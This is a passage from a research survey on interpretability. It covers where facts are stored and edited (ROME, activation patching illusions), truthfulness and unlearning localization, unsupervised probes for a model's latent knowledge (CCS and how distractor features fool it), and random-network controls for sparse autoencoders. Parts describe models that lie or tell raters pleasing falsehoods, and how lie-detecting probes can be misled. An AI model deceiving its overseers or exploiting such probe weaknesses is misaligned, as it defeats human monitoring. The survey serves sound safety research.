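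The result does not show that causal tracing is wrong. Hase and colleagues still regard it as a reasonable measure of where activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, but they think this is a different question from where to change the weights. ROME is still a good editor, and early to middle layers are still good places to use it. There is also still reason to emphasize the last token of the subject, because ROME does better there on average, although Hase and colleagues point out that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence here too.

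They suggested a reason why edits succeed at other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, so one part of the original account arguably predicted the result that undermined another part. Oddly, both papers cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues on reordering a model's layers, one to claim that reordering does little harm and the other to claim that it does a lot.

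Hase and colleagues used only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so the relation between locating and editing a fact could differ for other knowledge or larger models. A fact may also not have a single location. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Localization* that the idea that each fact is stored in a few fixed neurons is too rigid, and that where a fact is found depends on the query.

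### How an intervention can create what it seems to find

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a mechanism that would explain why ROME works in the wrong layers. They were studying a more precise form of activation patching. Models often seem to represent a property as a direction in the space of activations, that is, as a particular mixture of many neurons. So instead of replacing a component's whole activation, researchers can replace only the part that lies along one direction. If **v** is a vector of length 1, and **a** and **b** are the activations from two inputs, then patching from **a** into **b** gives

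patched activation = **b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**) **v**

The patch might change the model's answer in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use **v** to represent the property. Makelov and colleagues guessed that this could happen if **v** is the sum of two directions. One, the *disconnected* direction, varies with the property, but nothing later in the model responds to it. The other, the *dormant* direction, could change the output but stays the same whatever the input. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

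They illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number *x* and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and

output = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

Unit 3 does all the work. Unit 1 is disconnected because the output gives it a weight of 0, and unit 2 is dormant because it is always 0. Now patch from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out unit 3 entirely:

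1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their components along **v** are 5/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. The patch adds (4/√2) **v** = (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network now returns 5, as if the patch had replaced the stored input. But unit 3 still contains a 1. The patch gave unit 2 the value 2, which it never has when the network runs normally. Patching either unit 1 or unit 2 alone would have left the output at 1.

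Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", where the answer is "Mary". To do this, the model tracks which name came first. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already worked out much of the mechanism and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used *distributed alignment search*, an optimization method, to look for a direction in that MLP that, when patched, would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

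| What the patch replaced | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The *residual stream* is the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, so information about the names has to go through it. The three patches have similar effects there. In the MLP, patching the direction has a substantial effect only when its disconnected part is included, and replacing the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The search also found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers had replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding an effective direction is weak evidence about what the MLP learned in training.

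ROME's rank-one edit and a patch along one direction change an MLP's output in nearly the same way. Each takes one number from the activation and adds a multiple of one fixed vector. An MLP also has many disconnected directions, because it expands its input to many more dimensions than it can pass on. In GPT-2 Small, at least 2,304 of an MLP's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues derived single-direction interventions that closely matched ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

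ROME can install a new fact by opening a dormant path through an MLP that played no part in recalling the old one. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts almost anywhere in the model. Makelov and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in ROME as an editing method, since editing is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

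### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they think such directions reflect how a network actually represents things.

They began with the tiny network. To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of a direction and see whether the effect shrinks. Wu and colleagues applied this test to unit 3, the one that does the work. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so a change along (0, −1, 2) has no effect on the output either, and unit 3 partly lies along that direction:

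(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

Patching from 5 into 1 using only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This loses four fifths of the effect, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale that part to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that this would make the apparent illusion even larger, but the patch along (0, 2, 1)/√5 then gives the full 5. The test still can't distinguish this direction from the misleading one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, which also gives the full 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output, so only one direction affects it, and every direction with any effect reduces to that one. The tiny network shows how an intervention can switch on a dormant unit, but it can't show whether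 the test detects this reliably.

The objections about GPT-2 are stronger. The patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues would call this a failure to find any structure and would not have reported the direction as a discovery. They also point out that the percentage in the table can be large even when the patch barely changes the probabilities. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference but leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this complaint, arguing that models often spread a signal over several components and that three contributions of this size together would reliably change the answer.

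Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiment on factual recall, in which each direction came from a single pair of facts. A direction found from so little data may only make the model output one particular answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences had different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

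Both groups concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction it found changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases in the residual stream but only 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether an explanation of how the model works should include a direction that can steer the model but that the model doesn't normally use. Whichever side is right, the comparison with the whole activation and the result with random weights are useful for reviewing a claim about storage.

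### The same question about truthfulness and unlearning

Other researchers applied the question in the title of Hase and colleagues' paper to other methods. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined *inference-time intervention*, which makes a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. In Alpaca-7B, the method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, then edits the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

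Wang and Veitch first compared these heads with 16 sets of 16 random heads, using the method's own kind of edit. Editing the selected heads worked clearly better (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and edits to the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This result would probably have satisfied a reviewer who asked for a random control.

But Wang and Veitch noticed that the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors it adds. If a head's probe is poor, its vector may be mostly noise, so the edit could fail there even if a better edit would succeed. They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Training edits at the selected heads worked about as well as training with no restriction on which heads to edit, but so, often, did training edits at random heads.

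Because 16 heads together might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, Wang and Veitch also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were each as effective as the unrestricted training, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The other 19 were less effective, so heads are not all interchangeable, but the probes had not identified the good ones. The heads selected by the probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, and Wang and Veitch think these heads may have more to do with what the model knows than with what it writes. They also distinguish two meanings of "localized". One is that the behaviour can be changed from a given place, which a successful edit shows almost by definition. The other is that the place is necessary for the behaviour, which one would need to know to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads.

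Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, studied *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Several methods look for the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and change only those. Lee and colleagues tested three of them on questions about invented authors, with 10% of the questions to forget and 90% to retain. Each method picked a tenth of the *value vectors* in the MLPs, the vectors that an MLP adds together to form its output. Changing a random tenth instead scored higher than all three methods on a combined measure of forgetting and retention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the random choice scored 0.529 and the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo 2 7B, it scored 0.582 and they scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

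These numbers might only mean that the methods are bad at finding knowledge. The same doubt applies to every earlier comparison, because nobody knew where the knowledge really was. Lee and colleagues got around this by deciding the location themselves:

1. Train the model on the questions to retain.
2. Choose a random tenth of the value vectors, and teach the model the remaining questions by changing only those vectors.
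3. Make it unlearn those questions by changing the same vectors, and in a separate run by changing an equal number of other vectors.

Knowing the true location made no clear difference in any of the 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. Every *p*-value was above 0.3. With one method in Llama, the true location scored 0.619 and the random one 0.625. With only five random seeds per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but a small advantage would not justify much effort to locate knowledge. A more serious limitation is that, according to Lee and colleagues, it is unclear whether the result extends to knowledge that models learn in the normal way, by changing all their weights at once.

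*LACUNA* (2026), a test environment for unlearning methods, also fixes the storage location in advance, though for individual weights instead of whole vectors. It does so because, as the paper rightly notes, grading one localization method against another's answer shows only whether the two agree, and both could be wrong.

Localization can also help predict where edits will work. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) describes a method for making LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes both images and text, forget particular people. The researchers restricted the same unlearning procedure to different groups of layers. Only the MLP layers with the highest tracing effects combined substantial forgetting with good retention. Editing middle-ranked layers produced too little forgetting, while editing random or bottom-ranked layers made the model forget the people but also lose much of the knowledge it should have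 kept. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but changing them produced hardly any forgetting. Causal tracing was therefore a useful guide among this model's MLP layers but a misleading one for attention, and the researchers could only find this out by trying the edits in both places.

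## Distractor features and the search for a model's knowledge, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who study where a model stores a fact can pick facts they already know, such as the location of the Space Needle. Finding out what a model knows is harder when nobody can check the answer. Asking the model is unreliable, because a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce falsehoods that the raters miss. An ordinary probe doesn't help either, because training it requires examples labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method for training a probe without labels.

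### How CCS works

In place of labels, CCS uses a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. The procedure starts from a set of yes-no questions:

1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", are a *contrast pair*, and exactly one of them is true.
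2. Run the language model on both texts and save its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this *normalization*, the most obvious difference between the two texts would be their last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true.

Call the two probabilities *p*⁺ (for the "Yes" text) and *p*⁻ (for the "No" text). Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all pairs of

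loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by being small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. The loss is 0.01 for a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

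For each question, the probe averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and outputs yes if the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which of the two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues computed each probe's accuracy under both assignments and kept the higher one.

They hoped that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. If so, a probe with a low loss would probably reflect what the model represents as true, even if its written answers were false. People could then use such probes on models that lie or that know more than people do.

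Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. They also tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect, which weakens this evidence, since the prompt may have lowered accuracy simply by being unusual.

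### Random probes and principal components

Burns and colleagues had not reported the accuracy of an untrained probe. Fabien Roger ran this routine check in March 2023, using untrained linear probes with random parameters. They averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. This is partly because each probe's answers are scored both as given and flipped, and the better score is kept, so accuracy never falls below 50%. But true and false answers must also lie far enough apart in these models that many arbitrary directions partly separate them.

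CCS still did better than the random probes. One of its inventors replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. The random probe is therefore a fairer baseline than guessing, and the comparison shows that training improves the CCS probe's accuracy. It does not show which feature the trained probe uses, because any feature that correlates with the right answers in these datasets would raise accuracy.

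Roger also trained CCS probes one after another, forcing each to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found at least 20 with similar accuracy. Many different planes can separate two clusters that lie far apart, so all 20 probes might be giving nearly the same answers. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it looked against the hope that only a few features behave like truth. The loss on new questions was more awkward. It was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by outputting 0.4 every time, so the probes could evidently be accurate without being very consistent.

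The second check used *principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of points varies most. The top direction of the differences between the two activations in each contrast pair serves as a classifier, without any reference to consistency. Burns and colleagues had already made this comparison and took PCA's good performance as a sign that truth is easy to find in models. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search (CCS)*, used it to assess how much the loss contributed. PCA reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, and a related method that looks for two clusters reached 98%. (Emmons used averages of 69.2% and 69.8%. The paper's table also appears with 70.1% and 70.2%, which would make the gap even smaller.) Emmons concluded that almost all of the performance came from the contrast pairs and very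 little from the new loss.

But Emmons also explained why the comparison is less decisive than it looks. Let *x* and *y* be the scores that a direction gives to the two texts of a pair. Both average zero after normalization, so

variance of (*x* − *y*) = average of *x*² + average of *y*² − 2 × average of *xy*

The first two terms are large when the scores are extreme, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the variance when *x* and *y* have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. PCA therefore rewards roughly the same things as the CCS loss, so its success can't show that consistency is unimportant.

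Both checks also left the data unchanged. In these datasets, the right answer may well have been the most noticeable difference between the texts in a pair. If so, a method that finds truth and a method that finds whatever is most noticeable would give the same answers, and comparing accuracies on this data could not distinguish them. *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that CCS failed to generalize in very basic ways and argued that, for conceptual reasons, it was unlikely to work, but did not show what CCS was finding instead.

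### Why the loss fits any feature

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that CCS fails because it finds the most prominent feature of the activations, whatever that is. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and they had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with CCS.

They first proved that the loss does not favour knowledge. Take any yes-no feature *h* of the questions, for example whether the question begins with "What", and write *h* = 1 for yes and *h* = 0 for no. Now consider a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its loss and its answer to each question are

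- consistency term: (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0
- confidence term: min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0
- answer: ½(*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)) = *h*

The loss can't go below zero, so this probe is optimal, even though it answers every question according to the question's first word. This is their Theorem 1. It holds because the loss compares only the two texts within a pair, not the answers to different questions, so those answers can form any pattern.

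Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Theorem 2 covers imperfect probes as well. For any probe and any yes-no feature, there is another probe with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions by that feature. The new probe replaces both probabilities with one minus their value on every question where the original probe disagrees with the feature. Farquhar and colleagues used a slightly corrected version of the loss in both their proof and their experiments, because the original loss favours low probabilities for no good reason.

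The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them from a real model's activations or that training would find them. CCS could still work in practice if something about the model, the prompt or the training happened to favour knowledge. But this would have to be shown by experiment, because the design of the CCS loss is no longer a reason to expect it.

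### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added *distractor features*, which are prominent but irrelevant properties of the text. They trained 50 probes from different random starting points in each setting. They also ran PCA and k-means, which sorts the pairs into two clusters. They used a random probe as the lower baseline and a probe trained with labels as the upper baseline.

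In the first experiment, the model read each film review in two versions, one followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive and the other by a statement that it was negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, all the unsupervised methods classified the original reviews well. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. The CCS probes varied with their starting point, but many separated the two words with 100% accuracy.

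The second experiment used a more realistic distractor, an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review's sentiment. The labelled probe worked well in all the experiments, so the right answer was still easy to read from the activations even when the unsupervised methods predicted something else.

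In the third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. The prompt contained examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered correctly except when the topic was a company, but it didn't give her opinion on the text to be classified. Almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answer.

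A researcher might make the last change without thinking about distraction. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers added instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid myths. One version addressed these instructions to a "Professor Smith".

The results for the three models differed quite a lot:

| Change to the prompt | Chinchilla (70 billion weights) | T5 (11 billion weights) | T5-FLAN-XXL (T5 trained to follow instructions) |
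|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Methods follow the word, except on topic questions, where only some CCS probes do | Similar but less accurate; all at chance on topic questions | Mostly resistant, though some CCS probes follow the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | Methods follow Alice after one mention | Methods follow Alice after one mention | Methods follow Alice after about five mentions, CCS less reliably |
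| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half of CCS probes follow Alice | Probes mostly detect whether the topic is a company, with or without Alice's bias | No clear effect |
| Instructions to be literal | Accuracy improves, especially for PCA and k-means | Mostly at chance | No systematic effect, though k-means improves with the professor |

The first two experiments are strong evidence that CCS can find something other than knowledge. The third is much weaker evidence because the effect appeared with only one model and one method. The fourth can be interpreted in another way. Farquhar and colleagues consider the instructions irrelevant to what the model knows, but a warning about myths may lead the model to work out whether a statement is true when it otherwise wouldn't. Burns and colleagues had said from the beginning that CCS needs the model to do this.

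It is also hard to predict which feature will be the most prominent. On the topic questions, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the right choice than with the added word, so PCA found the right choice. This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers could see which feature was more prominent only after plotting the activations.

The experiments also did not establish that the probes track a character's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a probe might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text, which would produce the same result.

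### Objections and credences

When Farquhar and colleagues presented the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, one reader objected that the "Banana" result should be impossible because both texts in a pair end with the same extra word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts the same probability, which would make the consistency term large.

One of the authors, Rohin Shah, replied that the probe learns a combination of the extra word and the label before it:

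| End of the text | Probe's output |
|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | 0 |
| "positive. Shed" | 0 |
| "negative. Shed" | 1 |

For a review with "Banana", the answer is ½(1 + 1 − 0) = 1, and for one with "Shed" it is ½(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The loss is zero in both cases. Normalization does not remove the pattern, because the output averages 0.5 over the texts labelled "positive" and 0.5 over those labelled "negative".

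This combination is an *exclusive or* (XOR), and a linear probe can compute it only if the model has a separate direction for it. Shah suggested that a model that represents two features linearly will tend to represent their XOR linearly too, even without an obvious use for it. Sam Marks thought this was absurd, but the experiments he ran to refute it showed that Shah was right. Marks reported the results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024).

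The XOR also makes the problem harder to fix. When CCS works as intended, its probe outputs 1 if the review and the label are both positive or both negative. This is the same kind of pattern, with the review's sentiment in place of "Banana". A normalization that removed every such combination would therefore also remove the right answer.

Another reader questioned whether Chinchilla has any knowledge of its own, apart from its representations of what various people would say, since it was trained only to imitate text that people had written. If it doesn't, no method could have found such knowledge in these experiments. That would limit what the experiments show about models that have had further training, but it wouldn't be a defense of CCS, because Burns and colleagues had also tested CCS mainly on models of this general kind.

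In the forum post, Farquhar and colleagues gave credences based on a poll of five authors. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for making AI systems safe, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. Their theorems cover only one loss, and a future method might use more specific properties of knowledge. But they expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and other AI systems, and those beliefs would be consistent too. For the same reason, they reject the suggestion that researchers could list the few features that look like truth and check each one.

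They also described a failed experiment in which they looked for cases where CCS clearly found the beliefs of a political group, using statements that implied both a political stance and a mistaken belief. The resulting probes were inaccurate and inconsistent, perhaps because of a bug or because Chinchilla was too weak. Most of the authors became less confident that CCS can find the beliefs of others, but still put the probability at 90% to 95%, while one put it at 75%.

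### Distractors as a standard test

Farquhar and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for future methods, which were to test them on the modified prompts and to measure how well a probe predicts the distractor as well as the right answer. They also asked researchers to show that the features a method finds reflect what the particular model knows and are not associated with something other than knowledge. They would be impressed by a method whose loss gave a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge, or by one with an objective way to tell whether that knowledge was among the features found.

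Other researchers soon built test environments and fixes for this problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, so researchers know when a model's answers and its knowledge should differ. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove distractors by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. If one cluster contains only the "Banana" texts, the XOR pattern within it is just the difference between "positive" and "negative", which normalization removes. The method depends on the pairs being clustered by the distractor, because if they were clustered by the right answer, normalization would remove the right answer instead.

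CCS remained in use, and in 2026 an AI research agent built it into a method of its own. Schouten and Bloem (2025) found a way to calculate the probe's direction exactly instead of searching for it, with accuracy similar to the original. An exact solution should remove the dependence on random starting points, but it does not by itself ensure that the direction represents knowledge.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive later test. Roger, who had run the random-probe check, is a co-author. The team used more realistic distractors and a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Besides CCS, PCA and random probes, they tested *bootstrapped prompting*, in which the model labels examples and those labels go into the next round of prompts. They also tested *easy-to-hard* probes,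 which are trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that they carry over to harder questions.

In one task, the model had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. Canavan and colleagues added one of three distractors to a solution chosen at random:

- A professor agreed with its answer. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
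- It had extra or altered punctuation. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- It was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

A reviewer who had tried only the change of tense would have passed nearly all of these methods. The distractor test is easy to repeat, but its result depends on choosing a distractor that the model represents prominently. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster-based normalization with the professor's opinion as the distractor, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

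They also tested the methods on datasets that already contained a distractor. One of these, LIAR, contains statements by politicians and others, with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method mostly predicted political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but almost every method still predicted leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components into one score. In another dataset, of comments from news sites, the methods had to detect sexually explicit comments. The ensembles did not help there, and every method except bootstrapped prompting predicted toxicity at least about as well as explicitness.

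Another weakness is sensitivity to the mix of right and wrong answers in the training data. If every claim in the data is correct, the text that says "True" is always the true one. Normalization removes the difference between "True" and "False", so it should also remove the difference between true and false statements. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) had already shown this problem. Canavan and colleagues confirmed that CCS and PCA did significantly worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. Both methods did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were incorrect, although the same argument applies to that case.

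Imbalanced training data matters for safety because dangerous behaviour is usually rare. In a test on sequences of computer commands, the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8B model. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to prominent features such as the length of the answer.

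Finally, to test confidence, they mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no objectively right answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were roughly as confident about both, or worse. The mix had accidentally created two more distractors. Some unsupervised methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, and bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

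## Old randomization tests applied to newer methods, 2025 and 2026

Randomization tests were well known by 2023, when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular. An SAE has two halves. From a model's activation, the *encoder* computes which few features are active and how strongly. The *decoder* stores one direction per feature and rebuilds the activation by adding up the active ones:

activation ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

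Here **d**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *z*ⱼ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features. A researcher can therefore randomize either the model the SAE is supposed to explain or part of the SAE itself.

### Random networks with interpretable features

In one of the earliest SAE papers, published in 2023, a team at Anthropic compared a small one-layer language model with a randomized copy. They trained an SAE on the copy after shuffling the entries of every weight matrix. Many features of the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others, which the team couldn't make sense of, responded to seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or mathematical text. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the statistics of the text alone would.

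One result in the appendix didn't fit this conclusion so well. A language model described each feature and then predicted from the description where the feature would be active, and the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. The team attributed this to single-token features, which are very easy to describe and predict. Among the other features, the trained model scored higher, and a human annotator also preferred its features.

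Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on much larger models. They trained SAEs on several layers of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared the trained models with:

- models whose weights they had redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
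- the same, but keeping the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the models as they were before any training
- a noise control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature, then saw passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped at every layer they tested, while scores for the noise control were near chance. The trained and randomized scores differed more in the smallest models. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also often similar for the two kinds of network.

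The examples suggest that the scores were so high because most of the sampled features had an obvious token to name. One feature of a randomized network, for instance, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", although Llama wrongly described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random networks. For each feature, they took the examples that activated it most and calculated the share *p*ₜ of the total activation that fell on each token *t*. The entropy of these shares is

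*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

A feature that responds only to the token "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized networks, it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way. But high entropy alone is not a good sign, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. The trained network differed in having some features with both high entropy and a good description.

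It may seem strange that a random network has any interpretable features. But a word still has the same vector each time it occurs, and random weights don't destroy that regularity. Suppose the input **x** is a mixture *D***z** of a few active ingredients **z**. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*W***x** = (*WD*)**z**

This has the same few components with different directions, so an SAE can still look for them. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were. They left open which of these effects matters more.

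The idea of this control was not new, and researchers applied it to larger models a little over a year after the Anthropic paper. They still had to decide what "random" should mean. Networks with weights redrawn to match the scale of the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained originals did. The researchers also had to choose what to measure, and a pipeline that compared only average description scores would have missed the difference in entropy.

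### The defence of sparse autoencoders

Soon after the preprint appeared, an outsider to the field started a forum thread asking how much the "SAE = dead salmon news" should change people's minds. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had already tried random weights in 2023, and attributed the similar scores to single-token features. This commenter considered the study a valid contribution because it covered many layers and included further experiments. Another blamed the evaluation methods and said they would "strongly bet" that the features of random networks are qualitatively much worse. According to the thread, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the procedure for describing features partly explained them.

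The two sides disagree less than the thread's title suggests. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well find meaningful features in trained models, and that their result is about the metrics. They also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. But if the metrics are at fault, a high average description score is weak evidence for any SAE, including those already praised for such scores.

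Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. It found that two of the metrics should not be used, and that the others vary more between repeated runs than the field had assumed.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Even on a trained model, an SAE might score well without having learned much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each artificial activation by summing about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

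*Explained variance* measures how well an SAE rebuilds activations. It is 0 if the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features are much more common than others, all four kinds of SAE reached about 0.71. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, although their explained variance was still about 0.67. So the task was solvable, at least in that version, and explained variance was a poor sign of whether an SAE had found the true features.

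Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the feature directions start out random and can move only a limited distance.

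If a metric shows that an SAE has learned meaningful features, the ordinary version should clearly beat all three. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12:

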